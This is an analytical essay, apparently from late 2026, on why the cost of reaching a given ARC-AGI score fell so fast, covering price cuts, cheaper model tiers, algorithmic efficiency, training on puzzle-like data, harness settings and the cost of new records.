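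Switching to a cheaper class of model has lowered the cost of the same score more than price cuts within a class have. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates from 2020–2026 data that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. At the faster of these rates, prices would have fallen less than threefold between the o3 preview and DeepSeek's July model. That leaves about a hundredfold of the 286-fold fall in the table unexplained. Most of this must be because an economy model can now do what once took the most expensive kind.

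Better hardware contributed little. By a common estimate, the cost of a given amount of computation falls by about 30% a year, which is less than a factor of two over the whole period.

Providers have also learned to use their hardware better. OpenAI reports that it cut serving costs by 20% by improving its kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations. It also made token generation over 15% more efficient by improving its use of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of this work, rewriting kernels and running hundreds of experiments on the drafting model.

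### A fivefold price cut in one day

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced new prices but no new ability. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Luna at 90.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 59.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in an entry dated the same day. A customer who ran the same model on the same puzzles before and after the cut would have paid a fifth as much for the same answers the second time. If the cost of a score halves every 33 days, this price cut equals about eleven weeks of apparent progress.

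OpenAI attributed the cut to greater efficiency. It quantified two savings, which would together lower costs by about 30% if both apply fully to Luna. Better routing of requests and reuse of earlier computation also lowered costs, but OpenAI didn't say by how much. Efficiency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI cut the price of its middle model, Terra, by only 20% that day and left Sol's unchanged. Unless the engineering helped Luna far more than the others, OpenAI must also have considered how much customers would pay for cheap models.

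That market had become very competitive. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes American companies cutting prices to keep customers who were switching to Chinese models. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026).

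Competition can push prices down to cost, or below it for as long as investors cover the difference. The Chinese commentator 研外之意, in *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局* ("History has already written the ending of OpenAI's price war"), suspects that OpenAI is selling below cost. OpenAI lost $9.3 billion on operations in the first quarter of 2026, or about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Amazon was profitable when it repeatedly cut the prices of its cloud services. But OpenAI's operating loss also includes spending on research and on training future models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI sells tokens for less than they cost to produce.

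DeepSeek had charged the same per token since April, so the $0.02 price doesn't depend on the July cuts. The price also doesn't seem to require a subsidy. Anyone may host an open-weight model, and Doubleword, a hosting company, offers this one at $0.18 per million output tokens, about a third less than DeepSeek. Customers who can wait up to a day pay $0.09.

Luna's price cut also affects other estimates of progress. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* notes that Luna matches the March flagship GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index at about one-thirteenth of the token price. That fall took about four months, and at the same rate prices would fall about 2,000-fold in a year. But GPT-5.4's tokens already cost 2.5 times as much as Luna's before July 30, and the remaining factor of five came from a single price cut.

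### How fast do prices fall on other tests?

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), the most careful study of this question, examines how quickly the cost of a fixed score falls and how much of that fall comes from better algorithms.

They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI, and historical prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the token count by the cheapest provider's price, as in the formula above. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (programming). GPQA-Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified had the least, with 21 prices for 19 models.

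They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(cost of running the test) = a + b × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + c × time

Here, s is the model's score. The second term accounts for better models costing more, so c measures how fast the price of a fixed score changes. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The table gives c as a yearly fall in price, with 90% confidence intervals in parentheses.

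| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 3.2-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The overall estimate is a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost per year, but the programming result is so uncertain that it is compatible with no fall.

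To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used only data on open-weight models, reasoning that competition between hosts leaves little room for profit margins to shrink. They then divided the yearly fall in cost by the yearly improvement in hardware. The remaining fall is about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts. The difference between the results for all models and for open-weight ones gives a rough idea of the effect of competition, which is small on the science test but a factor of 2.5 on the mathematics test.

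The threefold estimate depends heavily on which models are included. When they included all open-weight models, even those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the yearly fall on the science test shrank to 1.2-fold, which is less than hardware improvements alone should produce. So the estimate describes the models with the best trade-offs between score and cost, rather than typical models. The hardware adjustment is also slightly uncertain. They divide by 1.43, treating the 30% as a fall in cost, but the title of the work they cite describes it as a gain in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give about 3.5-fold.

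High scores got cheaper much faster than low ones. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Yet the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record took a larger model or more reasoning. The 3- to 18-fold estimate rests on only five to seven record-setting models per test. With spending held constant, about half of the apparent progress on the science test disappeared.

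Epoch AI had earlier found much faster declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. But these figures track the price per token and ignore the number of tokens a model uses. A model that charges half as much per token but reasons for ten times as long looks cheaper by this measure, although the customer pays five times as much. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower, along with a later starting date and almost ten times as many models per test.

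### Progress in algorithms

Other researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much computation it takes to train a model to a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale and estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

This is roughly consistent with the threefold estimate, though it seems faster. When developers balance a model's size against the amount of training data, its size grows with about the square root of training computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold, the model can be about √6 ≈ 2.4 times smaller, and each token becomes cheaper by about the same factor. Shorter reasoning could account for the rest.

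MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that algorithms become 16 to 60 times more efficient each year at reaching abilities that some model already has. By the same square-root rule, tokens would become 4 to 8 times cheaper each year. The estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used far more computation than necessary. The o3 preview causes the same problem for estimates of how fast ARC-AGI prices fell.

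### Why ARC-AGI prices fell faster

The price of scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 halved every 33 days, or fell about 2,100-fold a year, hundreds of times faster than the average declines Gundlach and colleagues found. Most of the gap comes from the 1,024 attempts. Without that factor, the price would have fallen 445-fold in total instead of 228,000-fold, or about 44-fold a year. That is close to the 40-fold yearly fall Epoch AI found for GPT-4-level science answers and the 31-fold fall Gundlach and colleagues found for the highest scores.

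The choice of endpoints explains part of what remains, since a regression averages over many models instead of comparing an expensive record-setting result with an unusually cheap one. The kind of task may matter too. A small model can store fewer facts, which hurts it on science questions but hardly at all on puzzles that require only what small children know. Prices did fall faster in mathematics than in science, which fits this explanation, though the confidence intervals overlap. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles.

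### Which savings can continue?

The largest saving came from making fewer attempts, and it can't be repeated on that scale. A system that makes two attempts can cut only one more at most, which would halve the price again.

Reasoning could still become much shorter, but the length of the answer limits the savings. An answer can have 900 cells, and a grid that large takes something like a thousand tokens to write out. Even without any reasoning, a model answering such a puzzle would be only about 35 times cheaper than one that uses 35,700 tokens.

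The switch from a premium model to an economy model also happens only once for a given score. Profit margins can't stay below zero for long, so a company that sells at a loss may later have to raise its prices.

Better algorithms and hardware can keep lowering the price. Together, they account for the 4.6-fold yearly fall in price that Gundlach and colleagues measured for open-weight models, which is a halving every five to six months. If these are the only two causes that continue, the price of a score that cheap models already reach should fall several times more slowly than the price of the December 2024 ARC-AGI-1 record did.

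There are two reasons to think this is too pessimistic. The first is that new one-time savings keep turning up. According to Latent Space, it was unclear a year earlier whether the steep fall in prices came from easy gains that developers had already used up, such as the switch to mixtures of experts. Prices have kept falling steeply since. A series of one-time savings can sustain a trend for years, even though nobody can predict the next one.

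The other is that AI models now help make themselves cheaper, and OpenAI expects this to speed up as they improve. The two gains it measured for GPT-5.6 together cut the cost by about 30%. To keep halving the cost every 33 days would take around 21 such rounds of gains a year.

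## Does a cheap score mean cheap novel problem solving?

Cost per task covers only the answering, unless the seller's prices also recover the cost of training. A company that merely hosts free weights, such as DeepSeek's, has no training cost to recover. This opens the way to an objection:

1. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of puzzles that resemble ARC-AGI tasks.
2. A model with that much practice needs less search to solve another such puzzle, so its cost per task falls.
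3. Cost per task leaves out what the practice cost.
4. The practice need not help with other kinds of problem.
5. So the price of an ARC-AGI score can fall a long way while unfamiliar problems cost as much to solve as before.

Developers could clearly do this. Whether they have, and whether such practice helps with other problems, are questions of evidence.

### Adding the preparation back in

The full cost of solving a task has two parts:

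full cost per task = preparation cost ÷ tasks served + running cost

Suppose a developer spends $2 million generating practice puzzles and training a model on them, and the model then solves each puzzle for $0.02. A rival model without this practice has to search for each answer, at $10 per puzzle. In this invented example, the first model's full cost per puzzle depends heavily on how many puzzles it solves.

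| Puzzles served | Preparation per puzzle | Full cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | $20,000.02 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $200.02 |
| 1 million | $2 | $2.02 |
| 100 million | $0.02 | $0.04 |

A leaderboard would list a cost of $0.02 per puzzle in every row. That is $9.98 less than searching, so the savings cover the cost of the practice after about 200,000 puzzles.

Suppose a customer has 500 puzzles of a new kind, and the practice doesn't help with them. Preparing a model for them would cost $4,000 per puzzle, so the customer pays for search instead, at $10 per puzzle. The leaderboard price has fallen 500-fold, but this customer pays the same as before. If the practice had halved the search the new puzzles need, the customer would pay $5 per puzzle. The objection therefore depends on how much the practice helps with new kinds of puzzles.

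The number of puzzles affects the cost per puzzle in real systems too. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The 67 cents covered training the network and answering the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or about 0.17 cents per puzzle. But the network learns from the demonstration pairs of all 400 puzzles at once. Someone with a single puzzle would have to pay for much of that training again and would probably get a worse result, since training on each puzzle separately cut the score to 20%. Vakde now reports the total cost instead of a cost per puzzle.

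### How much practice have the models had?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. This was within the rules, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles to teach solvers the format and the basic concepts. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it reported the results, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

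Comparing the o3 preview with the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 does not isolate the effect of training on ARC-AGI data. OpenAI stated that it had not trained the released model directly on that data, and the model scored 53% at medium effort, against 75.7% for the preview's smaller run. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model was also smaller, had a different architecture and used less computation, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

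For later models, the best-known evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. ARC Prize sends models the grids as plain numbers and doesn't mention ARC-AGI or colors, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta. Those are the colors ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. They couldn't tell whether Google had included it on purpose, or how much it raised the score. The color code by itself is weak evidence that Google trained the model for the test on purpose, because a model could learn the code from puzzles, software and discussions posted online since 2019.

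The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could practice on a much larger scale. A model generates puzzles in the ARC-AGI style and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, almost any new one will resemble something from training, so the model hardly needs to adapt during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not, but the Gemini example is the only direct evidence it gives.

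Vakde makes a similar argument from the pattern of scores. Models without reasoning training still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2, while reasoning models' scores have climbed steadily, so Vakde concludes that the gains must come from the later stages of training. That seems right, but those stages also include a lot of mathematics and programming, which could improve puzzle solving without any practice on puzzles.

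The contest winners publish their methods, so we don't have to guess how their systems work. NVARC, the 2025 winner, started with a 4-billion-parameter language model. Vahdati and colleagues report that the year's winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC's cost of $0.20 per task covers only the run on the contest's computers, not the earlier work of making those examples and training on them.

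NVARC's system did adapt during the contest through test-time training, which adjusted the model's weights on each puzzle's demonstration pairs before it answered. The runner-up, the ARChitects, used a model that fills in a masked grid and repeatedly revises its answer. MindsAI, in third place, combined test-time training with many altered copies of each puzzle. So the contest price includes some learning on unfamiliar tasks, on top of the preparation.

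Training can also replace search directly. The SOAR system has a language model search for programs that solve puzzles, then trains the model on the records of its searches. Chollet and colleagues credit it with improving the ARC-AGI-1 performance of open-source models by up to 52%.

### Small models that only do puzzles

Some systems score respectably on ARC-AGI puzzles but can't do anything else. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek V4 Flash. It starts from a rough answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. In each step, it updates a set of internal working values several times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then updates the answer.

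Vakde objects to the figure of 7 million because the system also trains more than 100 million other weights, which store representations of its inputs. In Vakde's view, this makes it more like a lookup table. Vakde's own network has no recursive loop and does about as well for 67 cents. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* reports that an earlier version scored 27.5% for $2, which was 1/333 of the Tiny Recursive Model's cost. That implies the Tiny Recursive Model cost about $670, roughly a thousand times as much as Vakde's later network.

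Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public contest leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. The previous year's winning system scored 24% with a model about 50 times as large.

These results support the objection, at least for moderate scores. A network with no general knowledge can reach a fairly good ARC-AGI score cheaply, so a cheap score at that level doesn't by itself show general ability.

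CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with almost no preparation. For each puzzle, it starts with a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters and trains it only on that puzzle, looking for the shortest description that reproduces the grids. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. At the hourly rate Vakde paid for a faster card, 20 minutes would cost about 15 cents. That is more than seven times DeepSeek's price for less than a quarter of its score, but CompressARC costs almost nothing beyond the running cost.

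### What happened when the puzzles changed

If practice on one version of ARC-AGI helps only with that version, systems should do much worse on a new one. The fairest test uses models released before the new version or shortly after it, because their developers had little time to prepare.

In December 2024, Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and a month later ARC Prize tested the released o3 on it. At medium effort, the model scored 2.9% at $2.52 per task, or about $87 per solved task.

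The table compares scores on the two versions. The figures for people come from Vahdati and colleagues' survey.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 77% | 60% | 1.3-fold |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | 5-fold |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | 6-fold |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% | 6-fold |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 42% | 2.3% | 18-fold |
| o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | 18-fold |

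CompressARC is a useful comparison because it wasn't trained on any puzzles beforehand. The fivefold drop in its score must come mainly from the greater difficulty of ARC-AGI-2, though its designers may also have built in assumptions that suit the older puzzles better. A lower score on the newer version therefore doesn't prove that a system relied on earlier training. Vahdati and colleagues found two- to threefold drops across very different kinds of system, and attribute them to a shared weakness at combining several rules.

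o3's drop was much larger than CompressARC's, which fits the objection. But 2.9% of 120 tasks is only three or four puzzles, so given chance alone, the true drop could be from about 12-fold to 40-fold. OpenAI also said it hadn't trained this model on ARC-AGI data, so any practice the model had on the older puzzles was probably indirect.

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, was even harder for AI systems. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.52 per task, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In March, the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, although people can solve all of its games.

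That comparison exaggerates the loss of ability, because ARC-AGI-3 penalizes extra actions heavily even when the model wins. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also attributes part of the low scores to the harness. Even so, the low price of solving grid puzzles did very little for a customer who needed an AI system to work out unfamiliar games in March 2026.

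### Three replies to the objection

In defense of the price trend, the scored tasks are unpublished and each follows its own rule, so developers can't get the answers in advance and can only practice on similar puzzles. We can estimate how much models gain from having seen the exact tasks by comparing their scores on public and unpublished ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq found many models doing significantly worse on the unpublished tasks. On average, though, the gap is modest. So memorized answers can't explain verified scores near 90%, but this comparison doesn't rule out practice on millions of similar puzzles as the explanation.

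Another reply is that the cheapest high scores now come from general-purpose models. DeepSeek V4 Flash also writes programs and answers science questions, and its developer would have had to train it for those uses anyway. Charging the whole cost of preparation to ARC-AGI would be as misleading as charging none of it. The ARC-AGI-3 contest provides similar evidence. ARC Prize reports that an entry by Tufa Labs, which later won the contest, ran a general Qwen model with 27 billion parameters inside a simple harness. The team found that its gains came from better base models and image input, and that its hand-built tools for the games made the results worse.

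The most important reply is that AI systems have reached high scores on each version of ARC-AGI faster than on the one before. ARC-AGI-1 took about five years, from its release in November 2019 until the o3 preview scored 87.5% in December 2024. A model scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 11 months after its release. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 six months after its release, in the harness that preserved the model's reasoning. According to Faisal, the best score in the plainer harness by December was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

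Astra also needed little experience with each game. ARC Prize reports that, in the harness that preserved its reasoning and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had tried to make every game different. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn new rules quickly within this format. But an action count, like a price, leaves out earlier practice, and Astra may have trained on many similar games.

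The recoveries may be getting faster because models are getting better at unfamiliar problems in general, or because developers are getting quicker at preparing for a new test. Four leading companies reported ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025, so they had a reason to prepare. If models were already good at every kind of unfamiliar problem, they should have done well on each version from the start, and they didn't.

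As scores recovered on ARC-AGI-2, the price per solved task fell again. In April 2025, o3 cost about $87 per solved task. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 solved 61.4% of tasks at $0.04 per task attempted, or about $0.065 per solved task. The price fell more than a thousandfold in 15 months, but only after the move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 had made the earlier price fall on ARC-AGI-1 nearly irrelevant.

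### Does practice carry over to new tasks?

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured this directly by having AI systems work through a stream of tasks and counting the feedback they used instead of dollars. For each puzzle, the system sees an input grid and can request up to eight demonstration pairs and give up to eight wrong answers. Each pair or wrong answer counts as one unit, and a puzzle the system fails to solve counts as the full 16.

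The main stream contains 200 puzzles based on 25 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Each task comes up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the learner can reuse the rule but not the answer. Lenton and colleagues then stop the learning and run two tests, one with new grids for the same 25 tasks and one with 100 tasks new to the learner. The saving is how much less the learner spends, as a percentage, than an identical system whose memory they erase before every puzzle.

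The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model.

| What the system keeps | Saving on familiar tasks | Saving on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes, in an ordinary harness | none | none |
| The demonstrations it has paid for | 37% | none |
| A working program for each task | 65% | 3%, within the margin of error |
| Updated model weights | 57% | 29% |

As the objection predicts, the stored programs make familiar tasks much cheaper but leave the cost of new ones almost unchanged. This was also true with a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. With expert instructions to save and reuse programs, it cut costs by 62% to 72% on familiar tasks in three different harnesses, but produced no measurable savings on unseen ones.

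When the model's weights were trained instead, about half of the saving carried over to unseen tasks. Practicing on 50 tasks rather than 25 raised the saving on unseen tasks to 40%, but practicing on 100 brought no further gain. So varied practice can make a model cheaper to use on tasks it hasn't practiced.

Part of this saving came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen tasks in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup without one. After training it solved 47 to 52. The improvement over 31 is the better measure of what it had learned about the puzzles. It also learned by imitating a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash. Neither that model's help nor the computation used for training counts toward the score. The unseen tasks use the same basic operations as the familiar ones, so the experiment doesn't show that practice on grids would help with something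 like an ARC-AGI-3 game.

### Which unfamiliar problems have become cheap?

A problem can have an unfamiliar rule or an unfamiliar format. The unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks have new rules, but developers have known the format since 2019. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, both the rules and the format were new to most models. A fall in price on one version is good evidence that new rules within a known format have become cheaper to work out. It doesn't show how much solving tasks in a new format will cost at first, and even expensive models got very low scores when ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out.

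Other kinds of problems will become cheap to solve sooner if developers can easily prepare models for them. Chollet and colleagues argue that current reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their training covered enough knowledge of the field and the answers can be checked. Grid puzzles meet both conditions at little expense, because they require only basic concepts and a computer can generate and check millions of them. In many other fields, people have to collect the knowledge and build the checks, which costs more. A business with a rare problem can't spread that cost over many tasks.

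The falling price of ARC-AGI scores is therefore most relevant to high-volume work where each case is new but of a familiar type, and where answers are easy to check. For a one-off problem of a new type, the price at which existing models solve a newly released test is better evidence. ARC Prize plans to release another such test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas.

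## Why do new records stay expensive?

In September 2025 Berman's system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, then the best result by a system built on commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its cost as $3,648, or $30.40 for each of the 120 tasks. Around the end of that year, Gemini 3 Flash passed that score for $0.23 per task, so the cost of reaching it had fallen 132-fold. But the cost of setting a record rose. The next system to push the record well past 54% combined several commercial models, scored 72.9% and cost $38.99 per task, 28% more than Berman's.

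Gundlach and colleagues found that on other tests too, the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell.

Records tend to be expensive while there is still room to improve, because each further point takes more computation than the last. But on ARC-AGI-1, the cost of the record score fell from $4,560 to $0.52 in 14 months, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's 98.0% left almost no room for extra computation to raise the score.

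### Equal gains for equal multiples

The o3 preview's larger run used 172 times as much computation as its smaller one and scored 87.5% instead of 75.7%. A factor of 172 is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points and each tenfold increase about 5.3:

score ≈ 75.7 + 5.3 × log₁₀(computation ÷ computation of the smaller run)

Researchers call this pattern logarithmic returns, meaning that each equal gain in score requires multiplying spending by the same factor. A tenfold increase in spending per task would add 5.3 points whether it went from $26 to $260, an extra $234, or from $4,560 to $45,600, an extra $41,040. If the trend continued, a perfect score would cost over $1 million per task, and probably more in practice, since these curves flatten near the top.

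Two results are too few to show that the line is straight, but Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o followed the same pattern over many more settings. One likely reason is that puzzles vary enormously in difficulty. A model might solve one puzzle about once in ten attempts and another about once in a thousand. Suppose that out of 100 puzzles, five need 1 to 10 attempts, five need 10 to 100, and five need 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves five more puzzles.

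Ord (2025) used this pattern to argue that o3 was less of an advance than it had seemed. Under ARC Prize's original cost estimate, the o3 preview's score rose logarithmically with spending, as o1's did, but was clearly higher for the same money. In March 2025 ARC Prize raised its cost estimate tenfold, which left the preview barely above o1's trend. Ord thought OpenAI's use of ARC-AGI puzzles in training could easily explain the remaining gap. He also calculated that in its larger run the preview generated about 43 million words per task, nearly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, for puzzles his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes.

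ARC Prize's current estimates are close to its original ones, so the preview is again well above o1's trend. That comparison depends on a price that nobody paid. The pattern is logarithmic either way, because multiplying every cost by ten moves the line sideways without changing its slope. Ord's praise for o3-mini is also still justified. The small model used about a thousandth of the computation and clearly beat the o1 trend, which is a real gain in efficiency.

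### Does an hour of AI work cost more?

In December 2025 Ord extended the argument to AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon: the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Horizons had grown exponentially for years, but few people had asked what it cost to reach them. Ord proposed this measure:

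hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ length of the time horizon

If a model has a two-hour horizon and a task of that length costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. If horizons and task costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If task costs grow faster than horizons, the best models become more expensive per hour of work.

Ord estimated these costs from a METR chart that shows how far each model gets with a given amount of spending. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the point where more spending barely helped, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. The human engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord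 took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising and that practical use would fall further behind METR's records.

The evidence that costs rise over time is weaker than the evidence that models are expensive to run near the limit of their abilities. Ord compared a handful of models and didn't plot their costs against release dates. Some of the OpenAI costs also appeared to be estimates based on o1's prices. He measured the price of record performance, which can rise while older abilities get cheaper. GPT-5, for example, cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks but only $13 an hour on 45-minute ones.

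One reply to Ord objected that the harness might explain much of the cost. In a long run, a model must track a growing record of its own work, and a harness that manages this record badly makes later steps more expensive. A company could also reuse existing code and send routine parts of a job to cheaper models. Ord called these good points but said he was taking METR's results at face value to show that people who extrapolate them often assume constant costs. Another reply raised the concern that the whole analysis depended on the quirks of one organization's tests.

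Newer prices still show a premium for the last few points. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 at $4 per task and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 at $26.50, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Scoring three points higher costs 6.6 times as much per task, though part of the difference may come from how the two companies set their prices. Neither price is hourly, so they don't settle whether Ord's trend has continued. However, ARC-AGI-3 strongly supports the objection about harnesses.

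### GPT-6 Astra's two prices

ARC Prize reports the cost of the whole ARC-AGI-3 test, which we divide by the 55 semi-private games to get the cost per game. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 ($475 per game) in one harness and 99.9% for $18,817 ($342 per game) in another.

The cheaper run scored higher because its harness kept more of what the model had already worked out. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI found in July that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

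OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. Together they nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and cut output tokens per point about 17-fold. The Provider Adapter, the harness in which Astra scored 99.9%, also uses both.

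Whether such help is fair depends on what the test is for. The Decoder reports Chollet's view that general settings are acceptable if all customers can use them and the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses made for the test and asked companies to report their settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a paying customer would get. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

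The table lists all twelve of Astra's results, with the cost per game in parentheses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 ($905) | 96.7%, $23,457 ($426) |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 ($694) | 98.0%, $21,298 ($387) |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 ($874) | 98.4%, $19,285 ($351) |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 ($740) | 99.9%, $18,817 ($342) |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 ($678) | 98.4%, $18,147 ($330) |
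| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 ($475) | 98.6%, $17,332 ($315) |

With the Provider Adapter, every increase in effort made the run cheaper. In the Standard harness, maximum effort was the cheapest setting too. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but finishing a game in fewer actions, and so with fewer calls to the model, would account for it:

cost of a game = number of actions × average cost per action

Suppose higher effort makes each action 50% more expensive but halves the number of actions. The game then costs 25% less.

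ARC-AGI-3's scoring strengthens this effect, because finishing a level in fewer actions raises a model's score as well as lowering its cost. Suppose people finish a level in 10 actions, and each of the model's actions costs $1. A model that needs 40 actions costs $40 to run and scores 6%, the square of 10/40. One that needs 20 costs $20 and scores 25%, and one that needs 10 costs $10 and scores 100%.

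A higher reasoning setting can also cost less on the grid puzzles when a harness makes the model revise its answers repeatedly. The Decoder reports that Poetiq's system solved 75% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for under $8 each with GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting. Poetiq thought this setting was probably cheaper than the one below it, because the model reached correct answers sooner.

This weakens the case that better scores must cost more, at least for long tasks where a model can waste many steps, but setting a record is still expensive. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took the ARC-AGI-3 record between March and July 2026 with 1.5%, for over $10,000. Astra's 99.9% run cost more in total, nearly $20,000, but the cost per point fell from more than $6,600 to $188, at least a 35-fold drop.

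### The standings in December 2026

Two months after Astra's result, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The table combines scores that Faisal reports with one from ARC Prize's list of results.

| System | Provider Adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

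The ranking depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads when all models use the same simple interface, but Astra leads when each company's own features are on. ARC Prize doesn't list the harness used for Fable's 97.7%, but it must be the Provider Adapter, because no model scored above 81.2% with the other harness.

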